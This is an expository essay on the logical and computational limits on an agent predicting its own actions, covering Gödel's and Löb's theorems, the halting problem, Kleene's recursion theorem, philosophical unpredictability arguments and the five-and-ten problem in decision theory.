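# Limits on an agent's self-prediction and how plans can be evaluated under them

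## Plans, self-models and the theorems about self-reference

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Most agents plan, meaning that they decide now on steps to take later. A plan usually succeeds only if the agent carries out the later steps, so planning requires self-prediction, in which an agent predicts its own actions. Since the 1930s logicians have proved theorems about what formal systems and programs cannot establish about themselves. Philosophers, decision theorists and computer scientists disagree about what those theorems mean for an agent that has to predict its own actions.

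A survey robot has one battery charge and a choice of two routes. The southern route earns 6 points whatever happens. The northern route leads to a ridge, where the robot has to choose again. If it turns back there, it gets home with its data and earns 10 points; if it presses on, the battery runs flat and it earns nothing. Let *p* be the probability that it turns back. The northern route is then worth 10*p* points on average, so it beats the southern one when *p* is above 0.6. But *p* is an odd quantity for the robot to estimate, because the program now choosing the route will also make the decision at the ridge.

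The example raises three questions. Is it logically necessary that the robot is uncertain about what it will do at the ridge, or could it in principle work out the answer? If it is uncertain, should it put its best estimate of *p* into the sum, or should it pick the best plan available and leave the decision about turning back for later? And what makes one plan better than another, and could an outsider check the northern plan against a model of the future and find it objectively good or bad?

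### Action sequences, contingent plans and policies

An action sequence is a list of steps with no conditions, such as "go north, climb, turn back, come home." The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* explains that such a list is rarely enough because, outside toy problems, an agent cannot be sure of the results of its actions, so its plan must allow it to react to them. What the agent should do now depends on what it will do later, which in turn depends on what it does now and what it observes in between.

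A contingent plan has branches for those observations. The robot might plan to turn back at once if the battery reads below half on the ridge, and otherwise to photograph the far valley first. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history of actions and observations. In symbols, π(*a* | *h*) is the probability that policy π gives to action *a* after history *h*, and for each *h* these probabilities add up to 1.

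The difference in size is large even in a small example. With two actions and two possible observations at each of three steps, there are 2³ = 8 action sequences. A plan that branches on observations has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choice points, so there are 2⁷ = 128 such plans. A policy must also cover histories in which the agent departed from it, which gives 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 choice points and 2²¹ policies, about two million, not counting those that randomise. Those extra histories matter here. A contingent plan to turn back at the ridge need not specify what to do two kilometres beyond it, since a robot that follows the plan never gets there, whereas a policy also covers that case.

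A self-model is whatever the agent uses to represent its own workings or future behaviour, and it is distinct from all of these. The robot may intend to follow one policy, have a self-model that predicts another, and actually follow a third.

### Uncertainty about the world, about computations and about oneself

Some of the robot's uncertainty is about ordinary empirical facts, such as whether there is fog on the ridge. It can reduce this uncertainty by looking.

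An agent can also be uncertain because it has not finished a computation, even when it has all the relevant data. Suppose the robot has an exact map of 400 waypoints and wants the shortest tour through them. The map determines the answer, but the robot has not finished the search. This uncertainty about what follows from known facts is called logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory cannot represent it, because the theory requires probability 1 for anything that follows logically from what is certain.

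*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can hold the whole game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what outputs each possible game would return for any inputs. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it, and the action she will choose is one of the facts about it.

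That last point introduces uncertainty about one's own coming choice, which overlaps with the other two kinds but is not fully covered by them. If the robot's program is deterministic and the robot knows both the program and the inputs it will receive, then its action at the ridge follows from facts it already has, and its ignorance looks like an unfinished computation. If the action depends on the fog, part of the ignorance is empirical. But the robot's reasoning about its own choice can help produce that choice, whereas the length of the shortest tour does not depend on how the robot finds it.

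### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system F consists of axioms and rules of inference, both specified so exactly that a machine could check any purported proof. The notation F ⊢ A means that F proves the sentence A, and F ⊬ A that it does not. F is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the first theorem in roughly this form:

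Any consistent formal system F that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that F can neither prove nor disprove some sentence G.

The proof starts by giving every formula and every proof a code number, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers. Write □A for the arithmetical sentence which expresses that F proves A. The diagonal lemma then supplies, for any property C that the language can express, a sentence D such that F proves "D if and only if the code number of D has property C". Take C to be "F does not prove the sentence with this number". The result is a sentence G with

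F ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

If F proved G, it would also prove □G, because F can verify any actual proof. It would then prove ¬G and be inconsistent. If F instead proved ¬G, it would prove □G, the claim that a proof of G exists, even though none does. That is impossible if F proves no false claims of this simple existential kind, which logicians call 1-consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a modified sentence for which plain consistency is enough.

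People often paraphrase G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends caution with this paraphrase, because the lemma guarantees only that G and ¬□G have the same truth value and that F proves this. The two need not have the same meaning.

The second theorem concerns consistency itself. Let ⊥ be some plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. The sentence ¬□⊥ then expresses that F is consistent, and the theorem is:

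If F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, then F ⊬ ¬□⊥.

F can formalise the first theorem's argument that G is unprovable if F is consistent, so F ⊢ ¬□⊥ → G. If F proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove G, which a consistent F does not.

### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether the opposite kind of sentence, one equivalent to its own provability, is true and whether the system proves it. Martin Löb answered in 1955 with a more general result. He credited the general form to an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

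If F ⊢ □A → A, then F ⊢ A.

If F proves "if A is provable, then A is true", then F proves A. A sound system therefore proves that conditional only for the sentences it proves anyway, even though the conditional is true for every A because everything the system proves is true.

The argument uses three facts about provability. If F proves A, then F proves □A. F also proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B) and □A → □□A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out the proof, which begins by assuming F ⊢ □A → A.

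1. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B such that F ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A).
2. From the first two facts, F ⊢ □B → □(□B → A), and so F ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A).
3. By the third fact, F ⊢ □B → □□B. Together with step 2 this gives F ⊢ □B → □A.
4. The assumption turns this into F ⊢ □B → A.
5. But □B → A is equivalent to B, by step 1. So F ⊢ B, hence F ⊢ □B, and hence, by step 4, F ⊢ A.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is ⊥. If a system proves □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to its own consistency, then it proves ⊥. Löb's theorem also answers Henkin's question of whether a sentence provably equivalent to its own provability is provable. If F ⊢ A ↔ □A, then F ⊢ □A → A, so F proves A.

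The theorem implies that an agent reasoning in F cannot have a general assurance that whatever it proves is true. Demski and Garrabrant show that, in the two-amounts problem, the theorem also leads an agent that acts on proofs to take five dollars when it could have had ten.

### Halting, and programs that contain their own source code

A parallel limit applies to programs. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, applied the diagonal method to computing machines. The now familiar form of the result is that no program H can take every program *p* and input *x* and correctly return 1 if *p* eventually halts on *x* and 0 if it runs forever. If such an H existed, we could write a program D that, given any *p*, runs H(*p*, *p*), then loops forever if the answer is 1 and halts if the answer is 0. When run on its own code, D would loop if H(D,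 D) = 1 and halt if H(D, D) = 0, so H would be wrong in both cases.

The limit comes from programs that never halt, because no general test can identify all of them. If a program halts, anyone can find that out by running it long enough, and a record of the run gives a proof in F.

It would be natural to blame all this on a lack of self-knowledge, as if a program could not get a complete view of itself. That diagnosis is wrong, and the reason is a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene’s Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, gives the modern statement. Write {*e*}(*x*) for the output of the program with code *e* on input *x*. Then for every computable function *f*(*e*, *x*), possibly undefined for some arguments, there is a code *z* such that

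{*z*}(*x*) = *f*(*z*, *x*).

The theorem guarantees that, for any computable function *f* of a program's code and an input, there is a program that applies *f* to its own code and the input it receives.

The proof needs only a routine function S(*e*, *y*) that takes a program *e* and data *y* and returns the code of *e* with *y* built in, so that {S(*e*, *y*)}(*x*) = {*e*}(*y*, *x*). Choose *e* so that {*e*}(*t*, *x*) = *f*(S(*t*, *t*), *x*), and let *z* = S(*e*, *e*). Then {*z*}(*x*) = {*e*}(*e*, *x*) = *f*(S(*e*, *e*), *x*) = *f*(*z*, *x*). When students asked Kleene how he had found it, he said, perhaps in jest, that he had just "fiddled around" with this property of S.

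Moschovakis proves, as one consequence, that there is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and prints its own description. The machine avoids an infinite regress of models within models because it stores a piece of text and a procedure for rebuilding its complete description from that text, rather than the complete description itself. Programmers call self-printing programs quines, and the logic-based agents in *Embedded Agency* use the same trick to refer to their own source code.

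So a program can have its full source code and compute with it. That does nothing to lift Turing's limit, and Keller (2010), in *The Recursion Theorem*, uses it to prove a close relative. Suppose H decides whether any given machine accepts any given input. Build a machine N that obtains its own description, asks H whether N accepts the present input, and does the opposite. H is then wrong about N. (A physical system wired to do the opposite of whatever prediction it receives is a counterpredictive device.)

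Even a program that is not contrary can be hard to predict. Suppose the robot's rule at the ridge is to try integers in a fixed polynomial equation, one combination after another, and to turn back as soon as it finds a solution. The rule does not refer to the robot, to predictions or to proofs, and the robot can store all of its own code, including this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, for any 1-consistent F, some equations of this type have no integer solution but F cannot prove that they have none. If the robot's program uses one of those equations, the robot will stay on the ridge forever, but F cannot prove that it will.

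Self-reference can also make prediction easier. Suppose the robot instead goes through the proofs of F one by one and turns back when it finds a proof that it turns back. F can prove the statement "the robot turns back if and only if F proves that it turns back." This is Henkin's case, so by Löb's theorem F also proves that the robot turns back. The robot finds that proof and turns back. Two robots may therefore have equally complete descriptions of themselves even though only one can derive what it will do.

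### What the theorems assume

The first assumption is consistency. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including every forecast and its opposite, so the theorems have nothing to limit.

F must also contain enough arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic, a weak system, is enough for the first theorem. The standard proofs of the second need a little more, something like primitive recursive arithmetic. A theory with less arithmetic can be complete. For example, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and a machine can decide every question in it. The standard first-order theory of the real numbers is also complete and decidable, even though it has both addition and multiplication, so strength is not quite the right measure of whether a theory can be complete.

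Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem also depend on how the system expresses provability. The three facts used in Löb's proof have to hold for □. Rosser's modified notion of provability picks out the same theorems whenever F is consistent, but F can prove a sentence, written with that notion, that looks like a statement of F's own consistency.

A sentence is unprovable only relative to a system. Any sentence that F can neither prove nor disprove becomes provable in a system that adds it to F as an axiom. The new system has its own unprovable sentences, as does every consistent extension of F whose axioms a machine can recognise. Turing's result is general in a similar way, since it shows that no single program can correctly decide halting for all programs. For any one program and input, however, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer, even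 if nobody knows which.

Finally, the theorems set no time limit on proofs. F ⊢ A means that a proof of some finite length exists, however long, so a sentence can be provable even if any robot's battery would run out before it could write down the shortest proof. If the robot's program is certain to stop within a fixed number of steps on known inputs, then F can prove what the robot will do, because a step-by-step record of the run is itself a proof. Incompleteness therefore does not rule out self-prediction in this case. The remaining obstacle is the time needed to write the proof, and a robot that tries to write it while still deciding adds new steps to the run it is recording.

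## The view that no agent can fully predict itself

A robot whose program must stop within a known number of steps could in principle derive its own next action, and the theorems of Gödel, Löb and Turing do not rule this out. Several writers have nevertheless argued that no agent can predict itself completely, however good its data and however fast its computer. Some of their arguments depend on how an agent reacts when it learns what it is about to do, and others on the memory and time that a detailed self-model would use.

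### Popper, MacKay and Scriven

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that even classical physics leaves some events unpredictable, because anything that makes predictions is itself a physical system. One of his arguments uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It concerns a predicting machine that will be asked tomorrow whether all the information it then holds is consistent. If that information is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, the machine cannot prove its consistency. Popper inferred that the machine cannot predict today whether it will be able to answer.

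That inference depends on how the machine handles questions about its own consistency. An engineer could build a machine that prints an error message whenever it is asked one. Anyone could then predict its response, including the machine itself. Gödel's theorem would still limit what this machine can prove, but it would not make the machine's behaviour hard to predict.

Donald MacKay, a physicist who worked on the brain, argued from 1960 onwards that a prediction can be reliable for everyone except the person it describes. He assumed for the sake of argument that brains are mechanical. Suppose an observer calculates what a woman's brain will do and tells her. If she believes the prediction, her brain changes, and the prediction is no longer accurate unless it allowed for that change. The observer could try to write a prediction that would become accurate if she believed it. But its accuracy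 would then depend on her belief, so she would not be mistaken if she withheld belief. MacKay concluded that until she has chosen, she is not unconditionally bound to believe any prediction of her choice.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued for a different limit. MacKay's observer has a prediction that the subject need not accept. Scriven described conditions under which the observer cannot rationally infer any correct prediction at all, even a secret one. The conditions are these:

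1. The chooser must take exactly one of two or more alternatives, and chooses so as to maximise expected utility.
2. The chooser wants to prove the predictor wrong, and values doing so more than the difference between the best and worst alternatives.
3. The chooser knows all the information *I* that the predictor uses, and can work out its consequences before choosing.

Suppose that *I* implies that the chooser will take some alternative *a*, and that this is true. The predictor, being rational, infers *a*. The chooser has the same information, so he knows that the predictor has inferred *a*, and takes something else. The prediction was therefore false, which contradicts the assumption. So *I* implies either a false prediction or no prediction.

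The chooser could also have used a randomiser, such as a coin, but with *n* alternatives the predictor would still have a 1/*n* chance of being right. Working out the prediction and choosing something else removes that chance.

Scriven compared the result with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. New information about the chooser may allow new predictions, but once the chooser has it too, there are choices the predictor cannot predict even with that information, just as a strengthened formal system has its own unprovable sentences. He also applied the argument to a person predicting their own choice, who could not know in advance how they would decide.

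Scriven granted the objection that people can often predict a compulsive person, or a rational and benevolent one, and said that the theorem does not apply where the second condition, the contrary motive, is missing. The third condition is also doubtful. David Lewis and Jane Richardson pointed out in 1966 that the time the predictor and the chooser each need depends on how much the other calculates. Scriven had assumed that both could finish, but there may be no amount of time that is enough for both.

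### Predictors inside and outside the world

In a simpler version of the puzzle, someone tells the chooser the prediction, so there is no race between two calculators. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, describes a box with a red light and a green light. It takes in a prediction of which light it will turn on, and then turns on the other. Such a box is easy to build. Yet if the laws of nature are deterministic, a being that knew them and the complete state of the world at some past moment should be able to calculate everything that will happen, as Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814. That should include which light the box will turn on, but the box makes any prediction it receives false.

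Dorst, following earlier writers, stresses that the difficulty arises only for an embedded predictor, one that is part of the world it predicts. An external observer could calculate both what the embedded predictor will say and how the box will respond. The observer's prediction is not an event in that world, so the box cannot react to it.

Let U be the complete initial state of a deterministic world. The laws then fix the embedded predictor's output P and the box's action A, so P = *g*(U) and A = *h*(U) for some functions *g* and *h*. The external observer only has to calculate *h*(U), but the embedded predictor succeeds only if P = A. Since U already determines both P and A, this equation may not hold. It never holds for the red and green box, because A is always the opposite of P.

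This is the strongest form of the view. Even with unlimited computing power and perfect information, an embedded predictor whose output goes into such a box will be wrong about the box. An agent that predicts itself is embedded in this sense, because its forecast is an event in its own workings and can affect what it does next.

### The diagonal program

The same conflict can be set up entirely in software. Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, build it from a supposed universal predictor of choices:

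1. Suppose a program A takes the code of any agent S and any input *i*, and always returns in finite time the choice, 0 or 1, that S makes on *i*.
2. Write a program R that takes some code *p* and runs A(*p*, *p*). If the result is 0, R outputs 1. If the result is 1, R outputs 0.
3. Run R on its own code. It outputs 1 if A(R, R) = 0, and 0 if A(R, R) = 1.
4. By the first step, A(R, R) is supposed to equal R's output. It never does, so A does not exist.

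Any actual program used as A must either give a wrong answer about R or run forever. If it runs forever, R also runs forever waiting for the answer and never makes a choice.

Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth also try to derive the result directly from the halting problem. To decide whether a machine M halts on an input, they build a program N that outputs 0 if M halts and 1 if it does not, and then ask A what N will choose. This fails because building N already requires a solution to the halting problem. The argument can be repaired by having N run M, output 0 if M halts, and otherwise never output anything. It then follows that no program can tell, for every agent, whether that agent will ever reach a choice.

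The philosopher Victor Gijsbers proposed in 2021 that this similarity to Turing's proof helps explain the puzzle of the red and green box. According to Dorst, Gijsbers thinks a solution has to explain in what sense determinism does not guarantee predictability. Turing's theorem is an example, because each step of a program follows from its instructions, but no general method can predict whether an arbitrary program will stop.

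Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, objects that the halting problem concerns questions with no time limit. Suppose that humans are deterministic and immortal, and that someone simulates a man to find out whether he will ever say the word "abibliophobia". If he has not said it after 50 simulated years, or after 1,000, the question is still open. But a finite simulation can show what he will do in the next hour. The red and green box acts at a known time, so something other than the halting problem must make it unpredictable.

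Syrakos is right that Turing's theorem does not directly cover the box, but a time-limited version of the diagonal program comes closer. Suppose the robot at the ridge runs a forecasting program on its own code for at most a million steps. If it gets a forecast in that time, it does the opposite. Otherwise it presses on. The robot always acts, but a correct forecast of its action must take more than a million steps, and by then the robot has set off. So no single forecaster can be both correct and on time for every agent, even if every agent is certain to act.

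### Which reactions rule out a true prediction

All these constructions use an agent that does the opposite of whatever prediction it receives. To see how much depends on that, consider an agent with two possible actions, 0 and 1, and let *f*(*p*) be the action it takes when it receives the prediction *p*. There are only four such functions. A prediction is a fixed point, *f*(*p*) = *p*, if it remains true after the agent reacts to it.

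| Reaction | Action if told 0 | Action if told 1 | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always does 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always does 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Complies | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Does the opposite | 1 | 0 | none |

Three of the four have a fixed point. Scriven's second condition, the wiring of the box and the second step of the diagonal program each specify the fourth. They show that some agents cannot receive a true prediction of their own action, but not that every agent is ignorant of every act. A robot that turns back whenever its battery is low will do so whether or not it has predicted it, so its prediction can be true and well founded.

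With more alternatives, a larger share of the possible reactions have no fixed point. Of the *nⁿ* functions from *n* predictions to *n* actions, (*n* − 1)*ⁿ* have none. This share is 8 out of 27 for three alternatives and approaches about 37 percent as *n* grows. These figures don't measure how often real agents react in each way.

The table also shows that MacKay's claim holds for an agent who complies. Either prediction would come true if she accepted it, so she has no more reason to accept one than the other. But the claim fails, at least for predictions of actions, for an agent who does 0 whatever she hears, because the prediction that she will do 0 is true whether or not she believes it. MacKay's argument is more plausible for a complete description of her brain, since believing something presumably always changes the brain in some way.

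Syrakos uses the absence of a fixed point to argue that there was never any paradox. In one of his examples, the equation *x* − 1 = 0 is easy to solve, but the solver must report the answer by adding it to the right-hand side. The equation then becomes *x* − 1 = *q*, where *q* is the reported value. A correct report needs *q* = *x*, and no number equals itself minus 1. In another example, a row of dominoes is about to fall, and the predictor must place a heavy block in one of two slots to signal whether the last domino will fall or stand. In the "fall" slot the block holds the last domino up, and in the "stand" slot it lets the domino fall. The predictor can work out exactly what each placement will do, but no placement makes its signal true, because the rules of the task conflict with the laws of the dominoes. Syrakos concludes that the failure does not show whether deterministic systems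 are predictable.

That diagnosis seems right, and it applies to self-prediction too. If a computer simulates the dominoes and itself, and has to move the block according to its result, it gets stuck when the simulation reaches the point where it moves the block, because the move depends on a result it does not yet have. Syrakos considers letting the computer assume an answer and correct it on the next round. The computer assumes "fall", finds that the domino stands, assumes "stand", finds that the domino falls, and never settles on an answer. In an ordinary task, where the answer does not affect the dominoes, the same procedure settles at once.

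Reactions that vary smoothly often cause less trouble for prediction than a choice between two actions. The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact and correct forecast of a vote even though voters react to it. If a candidate's actual share of the vote changes without jumps as the published share goes from 0 to 100 percent, the two must be equal at some point. Scriven replied that there can be a jump at 50 percent. To put numbers on his example, suppose that 54 percent of voters favour a candidate, but 6 percent of all voters will desert her if she is forecast to win. She then gets 48 percent after any forecast above 50 percent and 54 percent after any other, so no published forecast can be right.

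Someone can predict even a contrary agent if the agent never learns the forecast. Scriven accepted this for a third party who has information that the chooser lacks. He added that someone with *n* alternatives can falsify at most *n* − 1 conflicting predictions, so with two alternatives, one of two disagreeing predictors must be right. Keeping the forecast secret is harder, but still possible, when an agent predicts itself. If the robot writes its forecast to a file that its steering program never opens, the forecast cannot directly change the outcome.

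### Why a complete prediction is not available from inside

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) argues that determinism does not imply that a perfect predictor could exist inside the world. In Newtonian physics, a list of past events determines what happens next only if the list is complete, since an unlisted body could exert another force. An observer inside the world could collect facts forever without learning that the list was complete. In special relativity, influences travel no faster than light, so some events that affect the box may be too far away to have affected the predictor by the time it makes its prediction. Under either theory, the predictor lacks information that would guarantee the result.

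Dorst replies that the predictor does not have to know that its information is complete, because it could guess this correctly. Dorst also imagines a small world of cells with marked edges, resembling John Conway's Game of Life, in which an inhabitant could visit every cell and reconstruct the whole state at some past moment. If the predictor's information is correct and complete, and it calculates correctly, its prediction should be true, yet the box still falsifies it. Dorst defends a solution that Ismael proposed in her 2016 book *How Physics Makes Us Free* and later gave up. On this view, laws of nature are summaries of everything that happens, including what the box does, so a predictor that had the right facts and calculated correctly must have been wrong about the laws.

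Neither solution is specific to self-knowledge. If Ismael's 2019 argument is right, no forecast made inside the world is absolutely certain, because a meteorite or a stray signal could always intervene. This applies to forecasts of the tides as much as to an agent's forecasts of itself, and one can still be very confident in both. The solution Dorst defends concerns only predictors whose output goes into a device like the box.

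Ismael also points out that the effect of a prediction on its subject can help the predictor. If a machine that displays "yes" or "no" is asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no", whatever it displays is false. If it is asked whether that answer is "yes", whatever it displays is true. The table's last two rows show these cases. Ismael compares deciding to answering the second question, because an agent that settles on an answer to "what will I decide?" makes that answer true. This explains how an agent can know its decision as it makes it. It does not give the survey robot a forecast at base camp, because the robot has yet to make the decision at the ridge and may not carry out what it decides now.

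### The size and speed of a self-model

The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that an agent cannot in general find out what it will decide faster than by deciding. Ismael answers that a faster method would make no difference, because the agent could respond to the result by doing something else. Her answer works for agents that might respond that way, but Lloyd's point, if correct, would also apply to agents that would not.

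Syrakos defends a strong version of this second kind of limit, which he traces to Popper. He argues that a computer cannot predict its own future even if nothing it does conflicts with the prediction. It cannot simulate all its atoms, because each bit of its memory consists of a great many atoms. If it tries to represent only its bits, each present bit can stand for only one future bit, so a machine with *N* bits needs all *N* for the self-model. Using any of them for something else, such as controlling an arm, leaves too few.

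Time poses a similar problem. Suppose the robot acts at step T, and its simulator takes *c* steps to reproduce each step of the run. Reproducing the whole run then takes *c*T steps. The simulation is itself part of the run, so it must finish before step T, which requires *c* to be less than 1. But a simulator that goes through the run one step at a time needs at least one step for each step it reproduces, so it cannot finish before the robot acts.

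Both arguments are sound for a complete simulation, one that reproduces every bit at every step. Syrakos concludes more broadly that only an idle computer could predict itself. He reasons that if a computer's state at time *t* represented its state at time 2*t*, then the state at 2*t* would represent the state at 4*t*, and so on. A finite memory would then contain an infinite future, which he considers impossible unless nothing ever changes.

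A counter that starts at 0, adds 1 every second and returns to 0 after 999 is an exception. At time *t* it shows the remainder when *t* is divided by 1,000. Doubling that number, and subtracting 1,000 if necessary, gives the reading at time 2*t*. Doubling again in the same way gives the reading at 4*t*, and so on. Although the counter never stops changing, its three digits and a simple rule are enough to work out every later reading. More generally, the current state of any isolated deterministic machine determines all its later states, so predicting an infinite future need not require infinite storage. Calculating a particular later state may, however, take a lot of computation.

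The limit on size is also weaker than it looks. Fewer than 2*ᴺ* strings of bits are shorter than *N* bits, so no code can shorten every state of an *N*-bit memory, but a code can shorten many particular states. For example, a memory with a million zeros in a row does not need a million bits to describe. Kleene's recursion theorem has already shown that a program can rebuild its full code from a compact description. The theorem also answers Syrakos's further objection that "predict yourself" is circular because the programmer must know the finished program to write it. It lets the programmer refer to the finished code in advance, but it does not guarantee a useful result, since a program that runs its own code and prints the outcome calls itself forever.

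A self-model can also leave things out. Syrakos says that weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into large volumes of air and ignore the separate molecules. He doubts that a computer can model itself this way, because a single bit may determine which branch of a program runs. That is true of some bits, but many have no such effect. To predict whether it will turn back, the robot may need its battery reading and its rule for low batteries, but not its camera images. A coarse model will sometimes be wrong, but a planner that can work with probabilities can often tolerate those errors.

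Some agents can be forecast exactly with little computation. Suppose the robot will spend an hour at the ridge improving its map, and the last line of its program then sends it home whatever the map shows. Before the hour begins, the robot can briefly inspect its code and predict that the mapping loop must end and that the program will then send it home. Making this forecast adds a few steps to the run but does not change the result, because the robot goes home whichever outcome it predicts.

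The robot with the million-step clock shows that no such shortcut works for every program. Between these extremes, how much an agent can foresee depends on its program, the detail it wants and the time it has. The arguments from size and speed rule out an agent running a complete copy of itself that stays ahead of the original, but they still allow an early, accurate forecast of a particular action.

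### Two papers from 2025

More recent work has tried to get a general result by combining these ideas with other parts of mathematics. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, joins incompleteness to chaos, the tendency of some deterministic systems to magnify small errors. If the initial error is ε and grows at least as fast as *C*ε*e*^(λ*t*), with λ positive, it exceeds a tolerance δ after at most

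T(ε) = (1/λ) ln(δ/*C*ε).

With λ equal to 1 per day, *C* equal to 1 and a tolerance 1,000 times the initial error, the prediction horizon is about 6.9 days. Measuring the initial state ten times more precisely adds only 2.3 days. Under the heading of uncomputable self-prediction, Ganguly claims that a consistent reasoning system cannot compute its own maximal prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments.

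This is a claim about how far ahead an agent can accurately predict its surroundings, over all starting states. An agent could know what it will do next without knowing that limit. The claim also lacks a full proof. Ganguly sketches one, relating the task of checking the error bound to the halting problem, but does not show how to turn an arbitrary halting question into a question about a horizon. If a system's λ and *C* are known, the formula above puts an upper limit on the horizon, so the search for it must end, whereas a search for a halting step may never end. Ganguly also appeals to Gödel's second theorem, but a system that cannot prove its own consistency may still be able to prove that a particular error stays small.

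Azadi (2025) claims in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* that for any truly autonomous system, some questions about its future behaviour are undecidable. Azadi defines an autonomous agent as one that has internal states that do not depend only on its present input, generates some of its actions from its own internal logic, and reads from and writes to its environment. Azadi's first theorem is that if such an agent aims to achieve arbitrary goals, it must be Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can.

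The conclusion depends on the phrase "arbitrary goals". In the proof, Azadi gives the agent the goal of simulating a universal Turing machine and lets it use the environment as the machine's unlimited tape. An agent that could achieve that goal would be Turing-complete, but an agent can meet the three conditions in the definition without having this ability. A heating controller with a timer meets them because it has internal states, can switch itself on by its own schedule, and reads and changes the temperature, yet it may have only a few dozen states in all. Azadi nevertheless drops the restriction to arbitrary goals in the first corollary and claims that every autonomous system can perform computations that nobody can predict faster than by running them.

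The undecidability in Azadi's argument also limits outside observers, and it concerns questions with no deadline, such as whether an agent will ever reach some goal. An observer who has a Turing-complete agent's code and inputs can still find out what the agent will do in its next thousand steps by running the code for that many steps.

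## The view that an agent can know its own action but is misled by proofs about it

A deterministic agent can sometimes prove what it is about to do. In what Demski and Garrabrant call the five-and-ten problem, such a proof leads an agent to get less money than it could have. The agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, cares only about how much money it gets, and knows its own source code and that of the small universe it acts in. It correctly predicts which bill it will take but is wrong about what it would have gotten by taking the other.

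### The five-and-ten problem

Write A for the agent's choice and U for the dollars it receives. The universe's program returns 10 if A = 10 and 5 if A = 5. The agent's program has two steps:

1. Search, up to some limit, for proofs in F of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = *x*, and if A = 10 then U = *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, take the five. Otherwise take the ten.

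If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. This is surprising because the five pays 5 and the ten pays 10, so one would expect the search to find nothing in favour of the five, and the agent to take the ten.

To see why, let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose F proves P. The agent finds the proof, in which *x* = 5 and *y* = 0, and takes the five. So A = 5.
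2. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. Since A = 5, the statement A = 10 is false. In standard logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true as well.
4. Both halves of P are therefore true. F can follow this reasoning by inspecting the two programs, so F ⊢ □P → P.
5. By Löb's theorem, F ⊢ P.
6. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the five.

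Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length, but the agent searches only for proofs up to a limited length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for limited searches, which applies to the agent once the limit is large enough.

The agent's proof of P, which Demski and Garrabrant call spurious, contains no logical mistake. P is true, and F can also correctly prove that A = 5. The mistake is to treat "if A = 10 then U = 0" as information about what the agent would have got by taking the ten. That conditional is true only because the agent does not take the ten. To choose well, an agent needs counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if it took each option. When the agent is deterministic, the option it rejects is logically impossible, so Soares and Fallenstein call the claims it needs counterpossibles.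 They discuss two attempts to formalise them, one using graphical models and the other using proof search.

Removing the program's default of taking the ten doesn't reliably prevent the error. An agent could instead look for any proof of what the two bills pay and take the bill that the proof shows to be better. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because there is a very short proof of the true payoffs. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If a programmer replaces the universe with a long computation that always gives the same outputs, the proof of the true payoffs gets longer and the agent finds a spurious proof first.

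An agent that uses probabilities in place of proofs has a related problem. It would normally judge the ten by a conditional probability:

P(U = 10 | A = 10) = P(U = 10 and A = 10) / P(A = 10).

If the agent is certain that it will take the five, this conditional probability is 0/0, which is undefined. Multiplying both sides by P(A = 10) does not help, because the equation then becomes 0 = 0 whatever the conditional probability is. So the agent could believe that the ten would pay nothing without contradicting any of its other probabilities.

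People rarely have this problem. Someone who knows that she will take the ten may think that she would have to be blind to take the five. That prediction is absurd but harmless because it concerns the worse option, whereas the agent's absurd prediction concerns the better one.

### Keeping the choice unprovable

One repair is to stop the agent from proving what it will do. Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. Researchers call this the chicken rule, after the game of chicken.

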